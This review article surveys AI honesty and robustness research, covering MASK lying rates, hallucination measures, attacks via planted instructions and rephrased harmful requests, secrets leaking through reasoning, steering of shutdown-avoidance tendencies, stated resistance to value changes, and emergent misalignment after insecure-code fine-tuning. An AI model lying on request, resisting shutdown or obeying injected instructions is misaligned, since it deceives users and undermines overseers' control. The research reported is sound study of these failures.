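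The automatic scoring also makes errors. On 150 hand-labelled examples, its final verdict matched the human one 86.4% of the time. An error rate of about 14% is tolerable when comparing a model that lies on 27% of items with one that lies on 63%, but it is a much bigger problem when both models lie on fewer than 10%.

The accuracy scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be inflated because the researchers used these two models to establish the true answers. A person searched for the answer only when the models disagreed, so any mistake they shared was recorded as true and would raise their accuracy scores. The honesty score is unaffected because it doesn't use these answers.

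### MASK scores since then

Some later models lie far less. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying on 95% of MASK items when it reasoned before answering. The post argues that more capable models now tend to be more honest on MASK, although the correlation is not strong. It also repeats the complaint that a high score could mean that models have become evasive or inconsistent.

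Greater capability is unlikely to explain most of this improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only three months before Claude Sonnet 4, avoided lying on 73% of items. Without extended reasoning, the average score across 11 capability benchmarks rose only from 63% to 68% between the two models, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because the 95% was achieved with reasoning turned on, but a change in training or in the use of reasoning is a more likely cause than a five-point gain in general capability.

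Models from other companies have not all improved as much. LLM Stats' *MASK* page lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 51%. It is unclear whether this is the share of answers that were lies or the share that were not, but either way the model lied about half the time. Grok 4.1 is much more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied about half as often.

The honesty scores of Anthropic's models have gone up and down as the models became more capable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's most capable model at its release, scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, according to its *System Card* (2026).

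Anthropic traced the decline to the system prompt, the developer's instructions on how the model should behave. When these instructions steered Mythos 5.1 towards a conspiracy theory, the model was more willing than its predecessors to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false but complied, partly because it considered the request low in harm. Ignorance therefore can't explain the false statements, and the reasoning is unusually direct evidence that they differed from the model's beliefs. The role-play objection matters here, because a developer who asks for an essay by a moon-landing sceptic may not be deceiving anyone.

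The same model did better in other tests. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models in about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which other AI models tried to draw out bad behaviour. It was less likely to misreport the contents of a file or to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. This finding is more relevant than MASK to a user who mainly worries about whether an assistant reports its own work truthfully, while MASK is more relevant to what the model will do for a developer who wants it to mislead people.

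The negative relation between capability and honesty found in 2025 no longer holds consistently. Recent Claude models are both more capable and much less prone to lie on MASK than the models in the original study. But Grok 4.1 is capable and still has a high lying rate, and Mythos 5.1 does worse than its less capable predecessor. The score seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on their capability. With the best scores around 95%, MASK also leaves little room to measure further progress, especially given the errors in its scoring.

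### Wrong answers and abstentions

Presenting a guess as knowledge is a milder failure than lying. Tests can detect it by counting wrong answers separately from abstentions. SimpleQA does this, and its results show that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini despite answering fewer questions correctly. AA-Omniscience, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, does the same for questions on 41 topics, which models answer without searching the web.

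If c is the share of right answers, w the share of wrong ones and a the share of abstentions, the main measures are:

accuracy = c

net score = c − w

hallucination rate = w / (w + a)

A guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The hallucination rate is how often the model answered rather than abstaining, among the questions it didn't get right.

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. A model could get this score with 57% right answers and 43% abstentions, for a hallucination rate of 0%, or with 78.5% right answers and 21.5% wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 100%. A leading net score is therefore no evidence that a model admits what it doesn't know. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave both more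 right answers and more wrong ones, so it would rank above Mythos 5 on accuracy alone.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports an even sharper split for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Among the models tested, it ranked first on both accuracy and the overall index, but fifteenth at avoiding hallucination. It led overall because it knew so much, since it wasn't unusually careful with questions it couldn't answer.

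Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, was more accurate than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that it made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These cases are closer to dishonesty than ordinary wrong answers are, because the model expressed more confidence than it had. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra hallucinated far less than its predecessor but was only modestly more accurate.

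Knowledge helps more when a question contains a false assumption, because a model has to recognise the error before it can object. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises April 2026 results in which Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for the small model Haiku 4.5.

### Admitting limits in Dutch government use

The City of Amsterdam treats factuality and honesty as separate criteria for choosing a language model. Its advisers said they could accept a model that fails to answer if it is open about its limits. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested 31 models for both. They measured factuality with Dutch translations of three benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. For honesty, they had various AI models draft Dutch prompts, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 530. A model should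 not simply answer these prompts, because each one either rests on a mistake or requires newer information, specialist expertise, missing details or something other than text. A panel of three AI judges decided whether the model had acknowledged the problem.

This is a different property from honesty in MASK. One prompt asked who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, when the country had never had one. Apertus 70B named Dries van Agt, a man, and later in the same answer said that there had been no female prime minister. The researchers counted this as dishonest because the model began with a wrong answer, but it looks much more like confusion than a lie.

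GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but an honesty score of only 0.14. Samson and colleagues call this the lowest honesty score of all, although their detailed results show four smaller models below it. The table gives the overall scores of six models and their results on three of the five kinds of prompt:

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Needs newer information | False premise | Needs more than text |
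|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Across all 31 models, those with higher factuality tended to be slightly more honest. But GPT-5, which scored three points higher than GPT-4o on factuality, acknowledged its limits about a third as often. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

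GPT-5 might have done better under other conditions. To treat the models alike, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, which probably hurts a model designed to use it. The specialist questions are also a doubtful measure of honesty, because no model scored above 0.12 on them and a model with the relevant expertise has less reason to deny having it. These questions can't explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, though, because GPT-4o scored only 0.04 on them. The gap comes mostly from requests that need newer information or something other than text, where a model can recognise the problem without specialist knowledge.

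## Controlled experiments on model size, training and reasoning time

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show why the newer model's answers less often include an admission of its limits. Controlled experiments can separate these causes, but usually only in small or old models. Training the same model at ten sizes is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a company's leading model. Most models in these experiments have fewer than 35 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones date from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning time is the easiest factor to study because researchers can change it in a finished model.

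### Size and resistance to attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models are harder to attack, using two families of open models. Pythia models come in many sizes with a consistent design and the same public training data, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is more capable, but its developers disclosed less about how they trained it.

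Howe and colleagues trained each model as a classifier on 20,000 labelled examples of a task, such as recognising spam. An automated attack then searched for a short string that would flip the classifier's answer when added to the text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a mistake afterwards was a failure of robustness, not of ordinary skill.

The table compares the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and the largest, with 11.6 billion.

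| Task | Accuracy without attack, smallest model | Accuracy without attack, largest model | Effect of size on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Attack success fell from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No visible improvement |
| Is an email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Uneven: attack success rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |

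On the first two tasks, accuracy rose by similar amounts, but robustness improved greatly on one and not at all on the other. The accuracy scores alone would not have shown which task had the robustness gain. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were even less regular, with size helping somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

Among the chat versions of Qwen2.5, by contrast, each larger model was better than the next smaller one at resisting the attack when it was used to elicit answers to harmful questions. These models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from it. They didn't vary the developer's safety training, so this part of the study can't confirm that explanation.

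Researchers also varied the amount of adversarial training, a defence in which they attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the right labels, and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, usually without any loss of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation, so smaller models reached that level with less computation in total. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but it didn't grow with training.

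Model size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings placed at the end of a text, then moved the string to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

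The study also asked who gains more when both sides spend more on computation. For each model, the researchers worked out what an attacker must spend to succeed on 2% of texts, given what the defender has spent on adversarial training. On the spam task, the relation had roughly this form:

attack cost = k × (defence cost)^s

The exponent s was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also used four times as much would succeed more often than before. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defence might eventually take less compute than attack, but this extrapolates from models that are tiny by current standards.

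The results apply most directly to classifiers, which companies use to filter what chatbots receive and produce. For chat models, they mainly undermine the assumption that size alone brings robustness. Defences seem to work better on larger models, but developers still have to build those defences.

### Reasoning time and resistance to attack

Letting a reasoning model write out more steps before answering raises its scores in mathematics and programming. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning time of o1-preview and o1-mini to test their robustness to attacks they had not been trained against. The experiment therefore directly tests whether one way of raising benchmark scores also makes a model safer.

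In the simplest task, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same thing happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

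In one version of the task, the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven. Attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning time increased, apparently because the model couldn't follow the pattern it was meant to copy with very little reasoning. A model can be too weak to be attacked successfully, as some base models probably were in the jailbreak tests.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning time without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers tried the successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore made attacks harder for people too, but far from impossible.

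More reasoning time didn't help much against one important kind of attack. When an automated attacker could freely rephrase requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning time. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A typical rewrite removes the obvious bad intention, and a general answer to the reworded question may not break any rule, even though it helps with the original request. This is a reasonable explanation, since more reasoning can't settle what a rule leaves unclear. The concern about misuse remains, however, because the attacker still gets the information.

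*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, cutting reasoning off at a set length or prompting the model to continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and got better at not revealing a secret contained in its instructions. Refusals of harmful requests stayed roughly flat, as in OpenAI's models. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one company's models or on its undisclosed method of extending their reasoning.

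The benefit reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning. Suppose that each token has the same small probability p of revealing something harmful, such as a secret password. The chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found this sort of decline when they scored the reasoning instead of the final answer. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. They acknowledge that this figure overstates the practical danger, because a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then not follow it. But a single mention of a secret in the reasoning is enough to leak it.

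Extra reasoning helps less against manipulated images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's experiment with a version of o1, attacks on image classification still succeeded 39% of the time at the longest reasoning time, down from 46%. The paper proposes that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which depends on whether its training included anything similar.

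To test this, they took three related models that describe images, one with no adversarial training, one with some and one with a lot. They added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture, then measured how far an attacker remained from forcing the model to produce a chosen sentence, so a higher number is better for the defender. After 300 steps of the attack, the instruction raised the number from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the model with some. The attack on the model with none succeeded despite the instruction. These are averages of only two runs, but the difference between the two adversarially trained models is large. In another experiment, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers had hardened the part that processes images.

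Like model size in the classifier experiments, reasoning time thus strengthens an existing defence. This also suggests why the findings on harmful requests are much weaker than those on planted instructions. "Ignore the marked passage" is a complete rule that the model can reread while it thinks, whereas a policy on harmful information leaves many cases undecided.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

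In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the version with probabilities and improved with reasoning on the version with code.

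In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As the model reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Some of the most striking results come from a weaker design, in which Gema and colleagues let models reason freely, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the fruit question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so these figures don't show that longer reasoning caused the errors. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed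 no such decline.

Gema and colleagues built these contrived tasks to expose failures. The failures did not appear on standard arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed them.

The study also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions on safety, such as whether they would mind being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the longest reasoning. For o3 the rate rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly changed. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more about its possible reluctance, often adding that it couldn't tell whether the preference was real.

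This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models less controllable. Most of the other question sets showed flat or noisy trends, and Gema and colleagues chose to analyse this one because its trend was clear. With nine models and 15 sets, a few clear trends could arise by chance. The questions also record what a model says about being turned off, not what it does. Results from tests that try to shut down a working model vary greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions.

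Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave models problems in mathematics, science and programming, but began the models' reasoning with a passage about a different question. A model that identified the passage as irrelevant could drop it and start again.

When the researchers showed models a passage and asked whether it addressed the right problem, larger models did better, and the largest were almost perfect. But after a short irrelevant opening, the smallest of five models distilled from DeepSeek R1 recovered better than the largest, scoring 1.3 times as high, although the largest did better on the undisturbed problems. Larger models tended to continue in the direction of the opening. In 29 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70-billion-parameter model stopped to reconsider its reasoning, but continued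 to work on the wrong problem.

The pattern also appeared in two other model families, which makes it more believable. It isn't purely an effect of size, though, because some of the distilled models are based on Qwen and others on Llama, and they therefore also differ in their earlier training.

Yang, Lee and colleagues then inserted an irrelevant opening into models' reasoning to steer them towards harmful requests. The smallest model in each family resisted best. When the same kind of attack came from the user, the larger distilled models resisted better. Whether larger models were more or less robust among the same five models therefore depended on where the attack entered. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can't insert text into a model's reasoning, but models that search the web while reasoning do take in text written by outsiders.

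### Mathematics training and instruction following

Some of the clearest experimental evidence on controllability concerns a kind of training that has driven recent benchmark gains. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems from existing tests, such as to answer in Chinese, use no commas or end with a given phrase. A short program checks whether the model followed each instruction, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems.

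Fu and colleagues tested whether reasoning training was responsible by training four small models. The models first learned to imitate about 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the combined effect of both stages.

| Model | Mathematics score before | Mathematics score after | All instructions followed before | All instructions followed after |
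|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.2% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.6% | 32.8% | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18.9% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.7% | 40.7% | 9.8% | 8.6% |

The second model fell from about 67 problems to 32, too large a drop to be chance. The others lost between 5 and 9 problems each, which could easily be noise. But Fu and colleagues also tried each stage separately and a variant of the reward, making 16 trained versions. Mathematics scores rose in 15 of them and instruction following fell in 15, so a small general decline is likely. All four models ignored most instructions even before this training, so the experiment can't show how much a model that follows them well would lose.

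A further experiment varied how long the reasoning could be during training. The researchers trained a small model that already reasoned at length, giving no reward for answers over a token limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%, but it followed all instructions on 19.1% of problems, up from 17.1%. With a limit of about 8,000, its mathematics score rose to 39.8% and its instruction-following score fell to 14.3%.

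Fu and colleagues think that a long chain of reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed all instructions from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. Because the reminder helped, the failure looks more like forgetting than disobedience, and capability research might well improve models' memory for instructions.

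The title's "losing control" is also rather strong for a study of instructions about commas and closing phrases. An agent that stops following a formatting rule after 8,000 tokens may also stop following an instruction not to touch a database, but Fu and colleagues didn't test rules that have consequences when broken.

Later work suggests that the trade-off between reasoning and instruction following comes from what the training rewards, not from an inherent conflict between the two. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning improved instruction following when that was its aim. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a way to improve a reasoning model's instruction following without retraining it, by merging in another model's weights while keeping the format of its reasoning.

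Instructions about the reasoning itself are harder still for models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning. None complied in more than a quarter of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. This is some cause for concern for people who hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, since they would most want models to follow such instructions on harder problems.

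### Steering and acceptance of changed values

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) reports an experiment in which larger models were not harder to steer than smaller ones. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid shutdown, gain resources and escape monitoring. Hoscilowicz gave Qwen3 models 76 written scenarios designed to bring out such behaviour, and added a short instruction either to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first or to be open and accept human overrides. Another AI model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the behaviour.

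| Model | Size (parameters) | Told to put its objective first | Told to accept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (pretraining only) | 4 billion | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Base (pretraining only) | 30 billion | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 4 billion | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Instruct | 30 billion | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking (trained to reason) | 4 billion | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Thinking (trained to reason) | 30 billion | 73.2% | 4.2% |

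One or two sentences of instruction moved the larger Instruct model from one extreme of behaviour to the other. Post-training mattered far more than size, since both base models were still at about 25% when told to accept control. The small and large trained models differ too little to interpret. The Instruct models' results, 4.2% and 2.8%, differ by about one response, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

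The study is evidence against the claim that greater capability must make a model harder to control, at least between 4 and 30 billion parameters, but it does not prove that the models are safe. The second instruction explicitly forbids the behaviour that the judge looks for, and the published comparison has no condition without an added instruction, so it does not show what the models do by default. The scenarios are also limited because they consist only of text, and proposing to evade monitoring is easier than doing it.

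Hoscilowicz points out that the same responsiveness that helps a developer make a model accept control also helps an attacker make it resist control. Accepting control from the right people and resisting it from the wrong ones are separate properties, and a single "steerability" score would rise if the model became easier for either group to control. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't monitor or limit later use.

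Less reassuringly, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were less accepting of changes to their values. The study compared existing models of different sizes instead of varying size alone, so its evidence is correlational.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked repeatedly and switched the order of the options. They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with some random variation around an average μ and a variance σ². The model's probability of choosing x over y is then:

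P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When averages and variances like these fit a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and the very largest had cyclic preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

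Greater coherence may explain part of the result on changed values. A small model that chooses almost at random can't consistently oppose a change to its values, just as a model without beliefs can't lie on MASK. As models grow, any preference becomes easier to detect, whether or not it gets stronger. Choosing "B" in a forced comparison is also very different from resisting retraining. Hoscilowicz's models endorsed either escaping control or accepting it, depending on a line in the prompt. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that stated preferences poorly predict how controllable a model will be in use.

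### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can change a model's behavior far outside that task. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to harmful behavior in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. When they asked the model about other subjects, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

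Two comparisons narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code with requests rewritten to say that the user needed it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

Whether a benchmark detects the change depends on what it tests. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could easily have missed the change, but its answers on TruthfulQA got worse. A coding benchmark that checks only whether programs give the right output cannot detect security flaws, let alone a changed attitude towards users.

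Ordinary fine-tuning can also appear to damage safety, but the measurements can be misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, including school mathematics and science questions. They measured each model's accuracy on its new task, then asked it 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard, an automated judge, to count the harmful replies.

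On the four tasks with checkable answers, accuracy rose for all four models, which makes 16 improvements out of 16. The rate of harmful replies rose in 11 of these cases and fell in five. Some of the changes are large:

| Model and new task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
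| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice science | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

The fivefold increase in replies rated harmful after training on school science, shown in the last row, reflects a lost ability to hold a conversation rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that many of the Qwen models' replies made no sense. The science task required a single letter as the answer, and the models had begun to answer unsafe questions with single letters too. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as harmful, although a single letter gives no harmful information.

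Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting safety together with capability, and checking that replies are coherent before counting the harmful ones. They measure coherence by perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. The check also matters when a judge counts only useful harmful information, because a model that can no longer answer coherently will then appear safe, and a method that breaks the model could look like a successful defence.

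Methods meant to protect safety during fine-tuning also need to be judged on both safety and accuracy. SafeLoRA, for example, limits how far training can move a model away from the changes that made it safe. With the safest settings, it cut the harmful replies of the Llama 8B model trained on school mathematics from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%, close to its level before fine-tuning. Other settings kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful replies. This is a much better trade-off, but a ranking based on safety scores alone would have placed it second.

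Whether measured safety rises or falls after training can depend on the test questions. After training on school mathematics, the same Llama model gave fewer harmful replies than the original on one set of unsafe questions, SORRY-Bench, and more on another, which the researchers had filtered to contain only clearly malicious requests. Controlled training can show that the new data caused both changes, but not which one should count as the effect on safety.

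## Successive model releases: repeated tests and recorded incidents

Outsiders can test each new model when it comes out. Comparing successive releases can show whether this year's models behave better than last year's, which is what a customer or regulator needs to know first. The comparison rarely shows what caused an improvement.

### Two years of agent reliability

The February 2026 preprint by Rabanser and colleagues covers 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. The final ICML 2026 version covers 15 models over 24 months. The researchers tested each model as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier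 audit had found errors in the other 24.

The agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in a changed format. Each agent then rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules. The twelve resulting measures fall into four groups:

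| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take the same steps and cost the same |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success |
| Robustness | How much of its normal success rate the agent keeps when conditions change |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

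The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time shouldn't get a good average score by behaving well the other 99%.

In the preprint, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by causaLens, a company that sells AI agents. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) reports that reliability improved at half the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and at one-seventh the rate on the other. Kahn gives the one-seventh figure for customer service but probably swapped the two benchmarks, because the preprint describes moderate gains on τ-bench, which tests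 customer service, and hardly any on GAIA.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the latest models are much more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The ratio of the two slopes makes the gap look larger than it is, because the reliability scores started high and had less room to rise. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the linear trend continued. They don't expect it to continue, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

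### How reliability varies with accuracy

Reliability can rise slowly over time and still be closely related to accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the two is 0.92, but ten more points of accuracy go with only 2.6 more points of reliability. The next table, calculated from Princeton's published scores, shows where those points come from. (It uses ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.)

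| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Extra points per 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.93 | 5.9 |
| Consistency | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 2.6 |

About three-quarters of the overall gain comes from predictability, which is scored as one minus the Brier score. As Ren and colleagues found for chat models, the Brier score improves almost automatically with accuracy. The predictability score therefore depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. This makes the high correlation weak evidence that more accurate agents are also more reliable in other ways.

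Even a plain calibration score can improve in this way. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence. Its confidence is 70 points too high if it succeeds on 20% of tasks, but only 10 points too high if it succeeds on 80%. Its calibration has improved only because it succeeds more often. Rabanser and colleagues found clear improvements in calibration and suggest that training has reduced overconfidence. That may be right, but all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench, so higher success rates probably account for part of the gain.

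Discrimination is harder to improve by accident. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent that always states 90% confidence does not improve its discrimination by succeeding more often. Across 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and discrimination is −0.32, based on scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 79.2% of the questions, had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57. With so few agents, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, but there is no sign that accuracy has helped these agents tell which of their answers are wrong.

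Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to predict there because the agent has few possible actions and the simulated customer's reactions may reveal a mistake. The improvement therefore offers little reassurance to a user who wants to know which of a web-browsing agent's answers to check.

The agents cope well with failing tools and changed data formats, and many of their scores on these tests are at or near 1. They have more trouble with reworded instructions, where they kept between 76% and 96% of their normal success rate, averaged over both benchmarks. Rewording the instructions still reveals differences between the models, but the other two tests have become too easy to show further progress.

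### The consistency formula

If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

This comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average of this value over all tasks.

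| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 |

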